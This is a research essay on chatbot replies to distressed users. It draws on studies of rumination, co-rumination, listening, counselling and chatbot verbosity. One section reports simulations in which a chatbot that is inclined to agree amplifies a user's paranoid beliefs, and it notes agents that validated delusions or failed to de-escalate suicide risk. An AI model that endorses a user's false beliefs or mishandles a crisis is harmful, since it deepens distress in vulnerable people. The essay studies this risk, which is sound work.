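Sbarra's storytelling group did not do well, which suggests that trying to understand an event is not enough. In *Tell me a story*, a reanalysis of the same project, Bourassa, Manvelian and colleagues (2017) examined how coherent 109 of the separated adults considered their own stories of the separation. People with more coherent stories were less distressed seven and a half months later, and people who were very caught up in the separation tended to have less coherent ones. This may explain the storytelling group's results, since people can be told to write a story without arriving at a coherent one. But the finding is only a correlation, as in Pennebaker's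 analysis of essays.

The most plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that writing helps when it leads people to new thoughts. A student who has never told anyone about a painful experience has a lot left to say, but someone who has spent three months asking why a marriage failed may only be repeating the question, which can become discouraging if they never find an answer. This explanation would also fit Pennebaker's finding about insight words. None of these experiments tested it directly, though, and some of the conflict may be due to chance, since there were about 30 people per exercise in Sbarra's study and 24 in the groups where Gortner found a benefit.

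### Standing back from the experience

Asking "Why did she walk out?" may help one person understand a quarrel but not another. Kross and Ayduk, whose experiments favoured distance over reliving, attribute this partly to point of view. People who relive a quarrel tend to replay what each side said. Picturing it as though watching two strangers, which is called self-distancing, makes it easier to consider why both people acted as they did. This makes reappraisal more likely because the person is reconstructing the event instead of repeating it.

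The evidence doesn't justify a chatbot routinely asking people to describe upsetting events as an observer would, with questions such as "How would a cousin who saw it all describe what happened?" *Self-Distancing May Be Harmful* (Giovanetti, Revord and colleagues, 2019) found that writing in the third person increased depressive symptoms compared with both traditional expressive writing and no writing. Changing "I" to "she" may not give a person any real distance. In Sbarra's study, the people who wrote their experiences as stories could also write as observers if they wished, and having that option didn't protect those who brooded.

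Gortner and colleagues emphasise self-judgement instead. They think brooding does harm because people condemn themselves for being upset ("Why can't I handle things better?"), whereas people who reflect attend to the same feelings without criticising themselves. Treynor and colleagues are less sure, because a thought like "What am I doing to deserve this?" may be a complaint about fate rather than self-criticism. If self-judgement is the main problem, validation may be one of the worst things to cut from a reply, because it could relieve some of the shame.

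### Going over it together

The developmental psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the idea of co-rumination in 2002, after surveying 608 schoolchildren about their friendships. Friends who co-ruminate discuss the same problem at length, speculate about its causes and dwell on how bad it feels. Rose found that children who did this more had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls reported co-ruminating more than boys did.

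Confiding in someone builds closeness, and going over the same distress repeatedly keeps it active, so a single conversation can do both. Rose's survey couldn't establish whether the talking or the unhappiness came first, because unhappy children also have more problems to discuss. Still, the pattern is a reason not to judge supportive conversations by how close or understood people feel, since friends may rate their talks very highly while making each other more miserable.

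A chatbot could co-ruminate without writing much. "What do you think she meant by that?" is only eight words, but it invites another round of speculation about someone who isn't there. Even the open question about which part the user keeps going back to might do this, depending on how the user responds.

Friends get tired, change the subject or start to avoid someone who keeps returning to the same problem. Nolen-Hoeksema and colleagues describe this loss of support as one of the harms of rumination, though it does at least end some of the conversations. A chatbot will discuss the same problem at any hour, as many times as the person raises it.

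### Evidence from simulated users

The most detailed account of how a chatbot could reinforce someone's thinking concerns false beliefs. In *Technological folie à deux*, named after a psychiatric condition in which two people reinforce a shared delusion, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe a loop they call bidirectional belief amplification. A user expresses a belief, and a chatbot inclined to agree endorses it in fluent, confident language. The user takes the endorsement as independent confirmation and states the belief more strongly. Because the chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, the stronger statement shapes its next reply.

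To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying social event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. More paranoia in either role led to more in the other.

The simulation shows only that the loop can occur between two language models. The researchers instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six styles, ranging from inquisitive to openly reinforcing paranoia, so they built in some of the reinforcement. The "user" was also a language model, which itself tends to go along with whatever it reads. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking.

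Belief amplification isn't quite the same as co-rumination either. A user may ruminate because they can't decide what happened. If a chatbot persuades them that the sister is cruel, it may end the rumination by making them certain of something false. If it offers a new theory every evening, it may keep them uncertain and ruminating. A test that measures only how strongly a user believes something would miss the second problem.

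Longer simulations are designed to track a patient's state of mind. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) ran 369 therapy sessions between six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character AI, and simulated patients with alcohol problems, based on 15 profiles. During each conversation, the software updated the patient's hopelessness, confidence and negative beliefs about themselves on scales from 1 to 5. The study highlights more acute failures than co-rumination, with some agents validating delusions or failing to de-escalate a risk of suicide. But the method is also suited to studying co-rumination, whose harm would build up over many replies that each look kind.

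A rising hopelessness score in a simulated patient is a program's prediction. It doesn't show whether a real person would lie awake after the session or call a friend the next morning. Steenstra and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that such tests can detect or predict harm caused by treatment, even when human actors play the patients. They designed their changing patient profiles to overcome this weakness, but the profiles would need to be checked against what happens to real patients. Therapy, like expressive writing, can also make people feel worse for a while before they feel better, so a bad score after ten turns might not mean lasting harm.

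There is much less evidence from real users. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies affected how people rated their own mood, but a change in mood during a conversation isn't rumination. Neither simulation project tested whether real people brood more after weeks of confiding in a chatbot. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning users to different styles of reply and asking them the five brooding questions before and after a month of chatting. For now, the claim that chatbots increase rumination rests mainly on studies of conversations between friends and between language models.

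### Less fuel, but no interruption

Even so, some cuts look sensible. A chatbot would add less to the user's rumination if it didn't speculate about the sister's motives or end every reply with an offer to discuss the funeral. The speculation gives the user more theories to dwell on, and the repeated offers give them more reasons to start again.

Short, non-directive replies such as "That sounds hard" don't interrupt a user's rumination. People can ruminate without any prompting, as Lyubomirsky's 2006 comparison of writing with thinking suggested. Distraction relieved low mood in the laboratory, and the brooders in Sbarra's study did best after writing about their day. To use either finding, a chatbot has to change the subject, which it can do with a short but directive reply such as "What do you have to get done tomorrow?"

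A chatbot should be equally careful about suggesting that someone go away and write for fifteen minutes. This could be good advice for someone who has told nobody about the quarrel. But someone who has gone over it every night for four months may simply do so again, and with the chatbot silent while they write, nobody would notice that they were repeating themselves.

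## What does a listener add by replying?

Researchers studying talking have made a comparison that the writing research lacks, in which people disclose the same thing but only some get a reply. Lepore, Ragan and Jones (2000), in *Talking facilitates cognitive-emotional processes of adaptation to an acute stressor*, showed 256 undergraduates a distressing film and assigned them to four groups. One group didn't talk about the film, and another talked about it alone. The other two talked about it to a confederate, someone working for the researchers, who validated what one group said and invalidated what the other said. Two days later, all the students watched the film again.

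Students who had talked, either alone or to the validating listener, had fewer unwanted thoughts about the film over the two days than students who hadn't talked. They also found the second viewing less stressful, apparently because they had fewer of those thoughts. Talking to an invalidating listener had weaker benefits.

The students didn't need a kind reply to benefit, and the wrong reply left them worse off in some way. This finding is among the most direct evidence for a chatbot that says little.

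Lepore and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004, and the results were less favourable to talking alone. The participants were female college students, 115 in the United States and 146 in Spain, and the film dramatised a real gang rape. A challenging listener replaced the invalidating one and offered the student a more hopeful way of looking at what she had seen. In both countries, the students who talked to this listener benefited most, in their emotions, thinking and bodily reactions. Talking alone and talking to a validating listener brought only modest benefits. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reports that only the challenged students recovered better than those who hadn't talked.

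Sample size may explain some of the discrepancy. If the groups were equal in size, each had 64 students in the 2000 study, but only about 29 in the American follow-up and 37 in the Spanish one. A modest benefit is easy to miss in groups that small, so the follow-up doesn't show that talking alone is useless, though it does suggest that a listener can add something by disagreeing.

Invalidating listeners weakened the effect of talking and challenging listeners strengthened it, though neither kind goes along with the speaker. The difference is presumably what the listener offers instead of agreement. Telling the user "You're making too much of this" would leave them with the same worry and a reason to be ashamed of it. Saying "Four months of silence isn't necessarily her final answer" gives them another way to see the quarrel, without claiming to know why the sister won't pick up.

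### Comfort and recovery

Nils and Rimé tried to separate the effects of sympathy from those of reappraisal. Each of 89 psychology students acted as the listener for someone close to them rather than a stranger, usually a good friend but sometimes a partner or sibling. While the student read instructions on how to listen, the other person watched a nine-and-a-half-minute video containing two teenage girls' accounts of forced prostitution in childhood, footage of cruelty at livestock markets, and scenes from Nazi concentration camps. The two then talked for five to ten minutes, and the student asked the same questions in every condition.

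The instructions varied in two ways. Students had to be either sympathetic or emotionally detached. They also had to either keep their opinions of the video to themselves or argue for a positive view of it, pointing out that such footage had led to tougher laws on sex tourism, the closure of the livestock markets and the trial of Nazis at Nuremberg. Two days later, the friends watched the video again.

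| What the listener offered | Upset right after talking (1–10) | Upset after second viewing (1–10) | Closeness right after talking (1–7) | Perceived benefit two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and reappraisal | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Sympathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Reappraisal only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Reappraisal made the video less upsetting, and the effect lasted. After the second viewing, people whose listeners had offered a positive view averaged 5.70, compared with 7.08 for the others. This difference of about 0.6 standard deviations means that someone whose listener had offered reappraisal had about a 66% chance of being less upset than someone whose listener hadn't.

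Right after the conversation, people with sympathetic listeners were more upset than people with detached ones (7.01 against 6.23), and two days later there was no significant difference. They did feel closer to their listener and less lonely, but those effects had also faded by the second session. Even so, they tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial (4.51 against 3.96, just short of statistical significance). Sympathy had neither given them a new perspective nor reduced their negative feelings, though the rating was partly based on both.

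Rimé's theory explains this mismatch by distinguishing relief from recovery. Bad experiences leave people wanting comfort, and when they get it they feel better and assume they are getting over what happened. But the thoughts that sustain the emotion may not have changed. The person may still want something the event put out of reach, may have lost a belief about how the world works, or may still interpret the event as they did at the time. The feeling then comes back, and so does the urge to talk about it. In earlier research, Finkenauer and Rimé found that experiences people had shared were, on average, as upsetting as those they had kept secret.

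The user who wrote about the funeral still wants the sister to answer the phone, and sympathy doesn't change that. A sympathetic reply could bring real relief each evening, which user ratings would reflect, and still leave the quarrel just as painful the next morning.

Nils and Rimé's study doesn't support their conclusion that simply putting an emotion into words made it worse, because all their participants talked, including those with detached listeners, and they had no silent group for comparison. If anything made people more upset, it was the listener's sympathy. Lepore and colleagues did include a silent group, and they found that talking alone helped.

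The experiment doesn't support cutting validation either. The instructions required every listener who offered reappraisal, even the detached ones, to insist that the friend's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate" before explaining how to overcome them. So the group that ended up least upset was supposed to hear validation without warmth, then a different view of the video.

Listeners could also offer good news, because the laws and the trials were real. A chatbot has no such facts about the sister, so it would have to either invent some, as the long reply did to explain her silence, or prompt the user to look for another view. *When chatting about negative experiences helps* suggests that a prompt can be enough. In that experiment, people discussed a negative experience in an online chat. They had less negative emotion and a greater sense of closure when cued to see it from a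 broader perspective than when cued to recount the upsetting details. They also used "you" more often to mean people in general, as in "you can't always get what you want". An online chat is closer to a chatbot conversation than anything involving a film, and the finding counts against questions such as "What happened just before she walked out?" if they only lead the user to relive the scene.

The timing of a reply may matter as much as its content. Nils and Rimé note that people usually share an emotion soon after the event, when they aren't ready to change their minds about it. When asked why they share bad experiences, most people mention comfort or understanding, and few mention wanting a new perspective. Nils and Rimé suggest offering sympathy first and reappraisal later. Their experiment didn't test that order, and it used a film about strangers, which is presumably easier to reconsider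 than a quarrel at your father's funeral.

### What an "mhm" does

Most listener responses are much shorter than a reappraisal. In 1970 the linguist Victor Yngve described a "back channel" through which a listener sends signals such as "yes" and "uh-huh" without taking over as speaker. Charles Goodwin later distinguished continuers from assessments. A continuer, such as "uh-huh", shows that the listener knows the speaker hasn't finished. An assessment reacts to what the speaker has just said, for instance with enthusiasm or outrage.

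Counsellors learn to use continuers deliberately. According to *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026), minimal responses encourage clients to say more. But clients may find a counsellor who asks many questions less empathic and helpful.

In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) similarly distinguish generic from specific responses. A nod or "mhm" is generic because it would suit almost any story, while wincing, gasping or finishing the speaker's sentence is specific because it suits only that moment in the story. By that test, "That sounds hard" is nearly generic, since it would suit a funeral, a lost job or a bad night's sleep equally well. The reflection "Four months on, you still can't tell whether you did something wrong" is specific because it fits only one message.

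To find out what such responses do, Bavelas and colleagues asked students to tell a stranger about a close call. In 29 pairs, the listener followed the story, in some cases to summarise or retell it afterwards. In ten other pairs, the listener had to count the days until Christmas while the speaker talked. During the first minute, the attentive listeners made about 13 generic responses and 4 specific ones, while the distracted listeners made about 6 generic and almost no specific ones.

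Speakers told their stories worse when the listener was distracted by a counting task. Raters watched the recordings with the listener's half of the screen covered, and scored the storytelling at 3.10 out of 5 when the listener was attentive and 2.15 when the listener was counting. Other raters judged brief summaries of the plots and found no difference, so duller plots don't explain the lower scores.

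The speakers in the first experiment knew about the counting, so they may not have bothered to tell the story well. In a second experiment, with 24 pairs, the speakers didn't know what the listener was doing. Half the listeners followed the story, while the others pressed a button under the table whenever they heard a word beginning with "t". The listeners with buttons looked at the speaker constantly and made about 80% as many generic responses as the others, but they made only 0.08 specific responses a minute, compared with 2.21 for the others.

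The stories were again told less well, especially at the end. Bavelas and colleagues checked the endings for faults such as rambling, choppy delivery and needless justification. The endings averaged 2.25 faults when the listener was counting words and 0.40 when the listener followed the story. One gifted storyteller described a summer job as a logger, when he and a partner had to outrun a falling tree and the end of it clipped his foot. His listener gave a slight nod and a smile. The storyteller then rambled about the job and explained what should have been obvious, that "we had to run for our lives basically".

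The listeners who counted words weren't silent, and they were concentrating hard, but on letters instead of meaning. The speakers had plenty of room to talk but no one following the story, which counts against the idea that a listener helps merely by leaving room.

Bavelas and colleagues suspect that the missing specific responses made the stories in their experiments falter, but they couldn't show this statistically because a faltering story also gives the listener less to respond to. They also warn against treating specific responses as better than generic ones, since even attentive listeners made mostly generic responses.

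Telling a stranger about a close call is also different from confessing something, and telling a story well doesn't mean the teller has recovered. Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond close calls. In a related experiment by Tatar, people described an experience that had made them proud or ashamed, and those with distracted listeners told shorter stories and felt less engaged. If people recover partly by turning an experience into a coherent story, as Pennebaker came to think, a listener who isn't following could reduce the benefit.

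### Rogers's case for holding back

Carl Rogers, whose style of therapy ELIZA's scripts imitated, argued in 1957 that therapists don't have to diagnose, interpret or advise. He thought clients change if the therapist is genuine with them, accepts them unconditionally and understands their experience from their own point of view. The client also has to perceive this acceptance and understanding, at least to a small degree. Under these conditions, he believed, people stop defending themselves and find their own way forward, so a therapist who directs them hinders the process.

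A therapist who follows Rogers may talk a good deal, mostly in reflections, so this isn't an argument for saying very little. *Humanistic psychotherapy* is the wider family of treatments that grew up around such ideas. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes their common core as an empathic, appreciative relationship and a focus on what the client is experiencing.

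Trials have tested a plain version of the approach, called non-directive supportive therapy, mostly for depression. Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues (2012) pooled 31 studies in *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression*. People who received the therapy ended up less depressed than those on a waiting list or receiving usual care (g = 0.58). They did slightly worse than people who received other psychological treatments (g = −0.20).

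That small gap disappeared once Cuijpers and colleagues controlled for researcher allegiance, a researcher's belief that one of the treatments is superior. This belief can affect how a trial is run. Someone testing a depression treatment they developed needs a comparison group, and supportive therapy is a convenient choice. The preferred treatment may then get a detailed manual and enthusiastic therapists, while the therapists in the comparison group may be told little more than to be supportive and give no advice.

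Cuijpers and colleagues also estimated what accounts for the improvement patients typically make in therapy. They attributed 33.3% of it to whatever happens without therapy, such as the passage of time, and 49.6% to factors that supportive therapy shares with other therapies, such as contact with an attentive therapist. They attributed the remaining 17.1% to the special techniques of other therapies. This last share may be too high, because it depends on the gap of 0.20 that allegiance could explain.

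A larger review, *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024), has since found nearly the same thing. Across 48 trials with 5,075 participants, supportive therapy helped more than control conditions (g = 0.53) but less than other therapies (g = −0.21). The benefit over control conditions varied so much between studies that a new trial might find anything from no effect to a very large one. In the 14 comparisons where supportive therapy was not the control group, the gap with other therapies shrank to −0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. The review raises the possibility that some researchers had designed the therapy as an "intent-to-fail" treatment.

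*The efficacy of individual humanistic experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* similarly argues that trials often define non-directive counselling poorly because they include it only for comparison with a favoured treatment. It also cites a large meta-analysis in which the counselling's disadvantage disappeared among studies with a low risk of bias. Researchers' allegiance to a therapy seems to affect results across psychotherapy research. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* examined 240 trials and found effects about 1.3 times as large, measured as odds ratios, in those whose researchers favoured the therapy.

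Schünemann and colleagues expected researchers' allegiance to affect the results of 50 studies comparing humanistic therapies with other kinds, but mostly found that it didn't. Allegiance made no significant difference to the comparison of symptoms at the end of treatment, but it did months later, when the gap in favour of other therapies was about 0.37 in studies whose researchers leaned against the humanistic treatment and 0.16 in the rest. Allegiance mattered for only two of the five outcomes they examined, and they concluded that there was no clear evidence of an effect. The humanistic therapies compared worst in studies of anxiety disorders and against cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to test and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

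Non-directive therapy probably helps depressed people substantially, and adding direction probably helps them only slightly more or not at all. Anxiety may be an exception. The benefit of non-directive therapy over control groups is several times the average effect Frattaroli found for expressive writing (0.15), but patients with depression have more room to improve than student volunteers, and weeks of therapy involve far more than a few writing sessions.

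This seems to conflict with Nils and Rimé, whose listeners achieved little unless they argued for a new view. The length of treatment may explain the difference, since those listeners had ten minutes at most. Over several weeks, a client with an attentive therapist may arrive at a new view on their own, as Rogers predicted, but these meta-analyses didn't test whether that happens.

### From the consulting room to the chat window

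Some of this should carry over to a chatbot. On average, depressed people seem to do almost as well without advice, provided that a competent listener stays with them. Prompting someone to take a broader view worked in a typed conversation. And a language model can usually respond to the meaning of what someone has just said, which the listeners counting words could not do.

Continuers are harder to transfer to chat because they depend on timing. In speech, "mhm" overlaps the other person's turn and encourages them to continue. Speakers also watch the listener's eyes, and Goodwin found that they often restart a sentence when they see the listener looking elsewhere. In a chat, "I see" appears only after the user has pressed "send", and it takes up a whole turn. Users who have more to say can still carry on, but those who had finished get an empty reply.

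Human counsellors appear to adjust to this. In the face-to-face sessions Qi examined, about 21% of counsellors' turns were minimal responses, compared with 4% and 5% in two collections of text-based counselling. The collections differ in language and in how researchers gathered them, so the medium may not explain the whole difference. Still, the spoken rate would be a poor target for a chatbot.

In Nils and Rimé's study, sympathy made participants feel closer to a friend, partner or sibling, someone they would keep seeing after the experiment. A chatbot's sympathy may instead make users feel closer to the chatbot.

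The least certain thing a short reply adds is what it signals to the speaker. Rogers thought that acceptance works only if the client perceives it, and a generic response is weak evidence of attention even from a person. The listeners who were counting words still nodded along. A generic response is even weaker evidence from a machine. ELIZA, for example, printed remarks like "I see" when it could make the least use of what the user had typed.

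But people may not reason this way. *Hear You in Silence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which voice assistants that said "hmm" and "yeah" made users feel more heard. It also cites a long-standing theory that people respond socially to machines that give even slight social cues. The paper notes that users often take a slow reply to mean that the system isn't responding. Yet users found its own text chatbot, which varied its pauses to suit the conversation, more human-like than one with a fixed pace.

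If a chatbot makes only one short reply, a reflection is probably safer than "I see" or "That sounds hard", because the user can check it against what they wrote.

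## How much do chatbots say to people in distress, and why?

When Shi and colleagues gave human listeners and chatbots the same instructions, the chatbots wrote almost four times as much per turn. In two experiments, people spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience by text message, either to another participant or to a chatbot. The researchers told both kinds of listener to be supportive, to ask open-ended questions where appropriate, and to keep each message to three or four sentences. Human listeners averaged 14.7 words a turn, and the chatbots averaged 56.6. GPT-4o averaged 47 words in the first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 66 in the second.

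The AI could easily write 57 words and stay within its four-sentence limit. The human listeners used far less of their allowance, partly because they had limited time to type.

Despite the AI's longer replies, people confiding in it wrote more per turn than those confiding in a person (28.7 words compared with 21.0). But they wrote only 34% of the words in the conversation, while those confiding in a person wrote about 59%.

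Therapists also write less than chatbots. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots answered the same scripted messages from two fictional people. One had a relationship problem involving both partners' parents, and the other had depression and social anxiety and eventually mentioned suicidal thoughts. The therapists wrote an average of 393 words in total, and the chatbots wrote 1,415.

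Much of the difference was advice and reassurance. The chatbots made 7.4 suggestions on average, compared with 3.0 for the therapists, and reassured the person 1.6 times, compared with 0.2. They also taught the person more about psychology. But they asked the person to elaborate only 3.4 times, while the therapists asked 6.6 times, and they named the person's emotions as often as the therapists did (1.4 times). The raters coded whole messages, so a list of six tips may have counted as one suggestion. If so, these figures understate the gap in advice.

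The chatbots in this comparison date from May 2024, and their replies varied a great deal in length. More recent work suggests that chatbots still tend to give a lot of advice. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) found that language models offered an average of 5.6 coping strategies in replies to people facing verbal harassment, while human supporters offered 1.3.

### A template for sympathy

Chatbots' sympathetic replies also tend to follow the same order. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three language models wrote 303 of the replies, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290. Coders marked each phrase with a letter for one of ten "tactics", such as validation, paraphrasing or advice. The researchers then searched the resulting strings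 of letters for a shared pattern.

The pattern they found begins like this:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark means that an item is optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the letters in the brackets, in any order. A reply may open with an expression of feeling such as "I'm so sorry" (X). It then paraphrases the person's message and validates their feelings (P and V), perhaps adds another expression of feeling or some encouragement (X or E), and moves on to advice, information and more paraphrasing (A, I and P). The full pattern adds further rounds of comfort and advice. It matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies, but only 40% of the human ones. In the model replies it matched, the pattern covered 85% to 92% of the tactics.

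The long reply about the funeral follows much the same sequence, from "I'm so sorry" to the suggested letter, except for its closing offers.

Gueorguieva and colleagues had fitted the pattern to these replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 new posts, with newer models and a language model to label the tactics. It matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the human ones, which were popular Reddit comments. Part of that gap arises because 68% of the commenters told their own stories. The pattern doesn't include personal stories, so a comment that opens with one can't match.

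In the original set, between 89% and 99% of each model's replies contained advice, but at most 11% contained a question. Advice was less common among the three newer models, at about 55% of replies for two of them and 81% for the third, so chatbots don't inevitably give advice as often as the original set did. The figures may also exaggerate how directive a chatbot would be in a conversation. A Reddit post calls for a single complete answer, and a writer who doesn't expect a reply has more reason to give advice than to ask a question.

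### What chaplains noticed

Chaplains spend much of their working life listening to people without diagnosing them or trying to fix their problems. In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) asked 18 university chaplains in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to build chatbots for students. The chaplains wrote the instructions in a tool for customising ChatGPT, then tested the chatbots with the kind of message a student might send.

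One chaplain described telling a chatbot "I recently lost my mother" and getting 300 words back, and thought a real person wouldn't talk as much. Another complained that the chatbot answered a general question with five points and no listening. A third objected to the pace and said copying it in her own practice would require "a lot more listening time". One chaplain called silence a powerful tool and said he could sometimes help a student just by being present, but an ordinary chatbot answers every message.

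The chaplains disliked the chatbots taking the initiative, as well as the length of their replies. One noticed that ChatGPT kept inviting her to give it more information, as if it wanted to be liked, though she doubted the word could apply to a machine.

Therapists and chaplains seem to disagree about how much chatbots should ask. Scholich and colleagues concluded that chatbots inquire too little, while Wester and colleagues report complaints about overly curious questions. The two professions have different aims, since a therapist needs information to decide on a treatment and a chaplain may want only to keep someone company. The chatbots also differed, and one chaplain had told a chatbot to ask a grieving student what was going on in his life and whom he had lost, so questions were to be expected.

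These opinions come from 18 professionals who had little experience with the technology and about five minutes to build each chatbot. Wester and colleagues didn't ask any students whether they felt listened to. Some of the chaplains' criticisms would also apply to shorter replies, because a chatbot has no face or tone of voice and has never lost anyone.

### Able to be brief

Chatbots might write long replies because they can't write short ones. Qi tested this using moments in real and role-played counselling conversations when a human counsellor had given a minimal response. There were 284 such moments in Chinese, 300 in Japanese and 299 in English. At each one, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the counsellor's next turn.

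In the spring of 2026, Qi tested GPT-5.4, then a leading OpenAI model. Given only the general instruction that it was a professional counsellor and should write the next reply, the model produced no minimal responses in Chinese or Japanese. Its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, where the human counsellors had written about 5. With another prompt, to prioritise a minimal response while the client was expressing emotions or describing experiences, it produced one at 97% of the Chinese moments and 82% of the Japanese ones.

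So GPT-5.4 can be brief. Some smaller models did worse, and Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave a minimal response at only 24% of the Chinese moments even when told to. In English, where Qi didn't test GPT-5.4, the older Llama-3 reached 95% with the instruction. The transcripts may have helped, because they often mark an unfinished sentence with a hyphen.

Qi concludes that strong models can produce minimal responses but struggle to judge when one is appropriate. The results under the general prompt support this, since GPT-5.4 was never brief at moments when a counsellor had been. The improvement under the other prompt is only weak evidence of better judgement, because that prompt told the model when to be brief.

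The test also contained no moments that called for a longer reply, so a program that always printed "I see" would have scored 100%. But counsellors who work by text give minimal responses only occasionally, so in a whole conversation that program would rarely respond as they do. To measure judgement, a test would have to include both kinds of moment and count replies that are too long as well as those that are too short. Qi acknowledges that the study didn't examine full sessions and that repeating "Hmm" could become irritating.

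### Training on invented conversations

One cause of long replies is the training data. Counselling transcripts are private and hard to obtain, so developers of counselling chatbots often train them on conversations that a language model has invented. Qi counted the minimal responses in four collections of invented conversations and in three that people had produced.

| Collection | Language | Source of the counsellor's turns | Counsellor's turns | Minimal responses |
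|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | English | Language model | 491,304 | 3 |
| SmileChat | Chinese | Language model | 309,698 | 69 |
| PsyDTCorpus | Chinese | Language model | 86,054 | 1 |
| CPsyCounD | Chinese | Language model | 24,220 | 1 |
| KokoroChat | Japanese | People, by text | 237,735 | 11,302 |
| PsyDial-D4 | Chinese | People, by text | 90,031 | 3,639 |
| AnnoMI | English | People, face to face | 4,859 | 1,005 |

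That is about one turn in 12,000 in the invented conversations and one in 21 in the human ones. To find these turns, Qi looked for short replies after which the client kept talking, removed questions, advice and greetings, and had a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, classify the rest. Errors by this classifier can't explain the difference, because only four of the 491,304 turns in CACTUS were left for it to classify.

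Counsellors in invented dialogues often express empathy and then ask a question. In PsyDTCorpus, 67% of their turns end in a question mark. A model trained on such dialogues has almost no examples of a counsellor who says "mm" and waits. Of two Chinese counselling models trained this way, SoulChat2.0 gave a minimal response at 0% of Qi's test moments and MindChat at 0.35%.

The clearest evidence that training data matters comes from a Japanese model, Llama-3.1-Swallow. Under the general prompt, it gave a minimal response at 2.7% of the test moments. Qi trained it further on KokoroChat, leaving out every conversation that had supplied a test moment, and the rate rose to 82.7%. Training on human conversations doesn't always have this effect. A different model, trained on the Chinese conversations in PsyDial-D4, reached only 12.7%, although minimal responses are almost as common in that collection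 as in KokoroChat. The Japanese model may have learned to say "I see" too often, which the test couldn't detect because it never called for a longer reply.

This explanation fits specialised counselling models better than general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers train them on far broader material. A later stage of training may matter more for these chatbots.

### Rewarding the fuller answer

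After a model has learned to produce text, developers usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the reply they prefer from each of many pairs. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its replies higher. If the raters even slightly prefer longer replies, this process can make the chatbot steadily wordier. Developers also use language models as raters because they are cheaper than people, and the chatbot can pick up their biases in the same way.

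Qi's results show how strong such a bias can be. Two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, graded each reply for quality and for how likely it was to interrupt the client. The quality score averaged ratings for comprehensiveness (0 to 2), professionalism and authenticity (0 to 3 each) and safety (0 to 1), so the highest possible score was 2.25. A lower interruption score is better. The results for Chinese were as follows:

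| Source of reply | Average length (characters) | Minimal responses | Quality (0–2.25) | Interruption (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, general prompt | 132 | 0% | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.4, told to be brief | 9 | 97% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Human counsellors | 5 | 100% | 0.46 | 0.12 |

When GPT-5.4 gave brief replies, its quality score fell by more than four-fifths and its risk of interrupting almost disappeared. The graders gave the human counsellors an average of 0.16 out of 3 for professionalism, and even rated their replies as far less authentic than GPT-5.4's long ones (0.59 against 2.97). Across all the models and prompts, replies with higher quality scores also tended to have higher interruption scores (r = 0.89).

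The scoring method explains some of this. A rubric that includes comprehensiveness will penalise "mm" by definition. Qi took the rubric from the CPsyCounD team, whose invented collection has one minimal response in 24,220 turns. The graders also saw the replies from every model side by side, so they were comparing a single syllable with several full paragraphs. The interruption scores have the opposite problem, because the graders could see that the client carried on talking in the next message, which would make almost any long reply look like an interruption.

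No client or counsellor rated the replies, so we can't conclude that the long ones were worse. But a developer who relied on this rubric would reject a chatbot for replying as the human counsellors did. Qi doesn't establish that any major developer uses the rubric, though the same risk applies to any automatic grader that scores replies one at a time for completeness.

### Do people prefer longer replies?

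This account extends to human raters only if people like the fuller replies, and people do tend to like what chatbots write. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI over human writers on empathy, and note that readers may take a longer message as a sign of effort.

Many studies can't separate the effect of a response's length from the effects of its other qualities. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, showed 830 people responses to 18 couple-therapy scenarios, written by therapists or ChatGPT. The participants could rarely tell which was which and generally rated ChatGPT's higher on principles of good therapy, including empathy. But the researchers set no length limits, so ChatGPT's higher ratings might be due to better writing or just longer responses.

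Gueorguieva and colleagues come closer to an answer because the human-written replies in their study were not short. A separate group of 500 people rated the replies to the 101 posts without knowing who wrote them.

| Writer | Average words | Perceived empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| People with psychology degrees | 234 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 |

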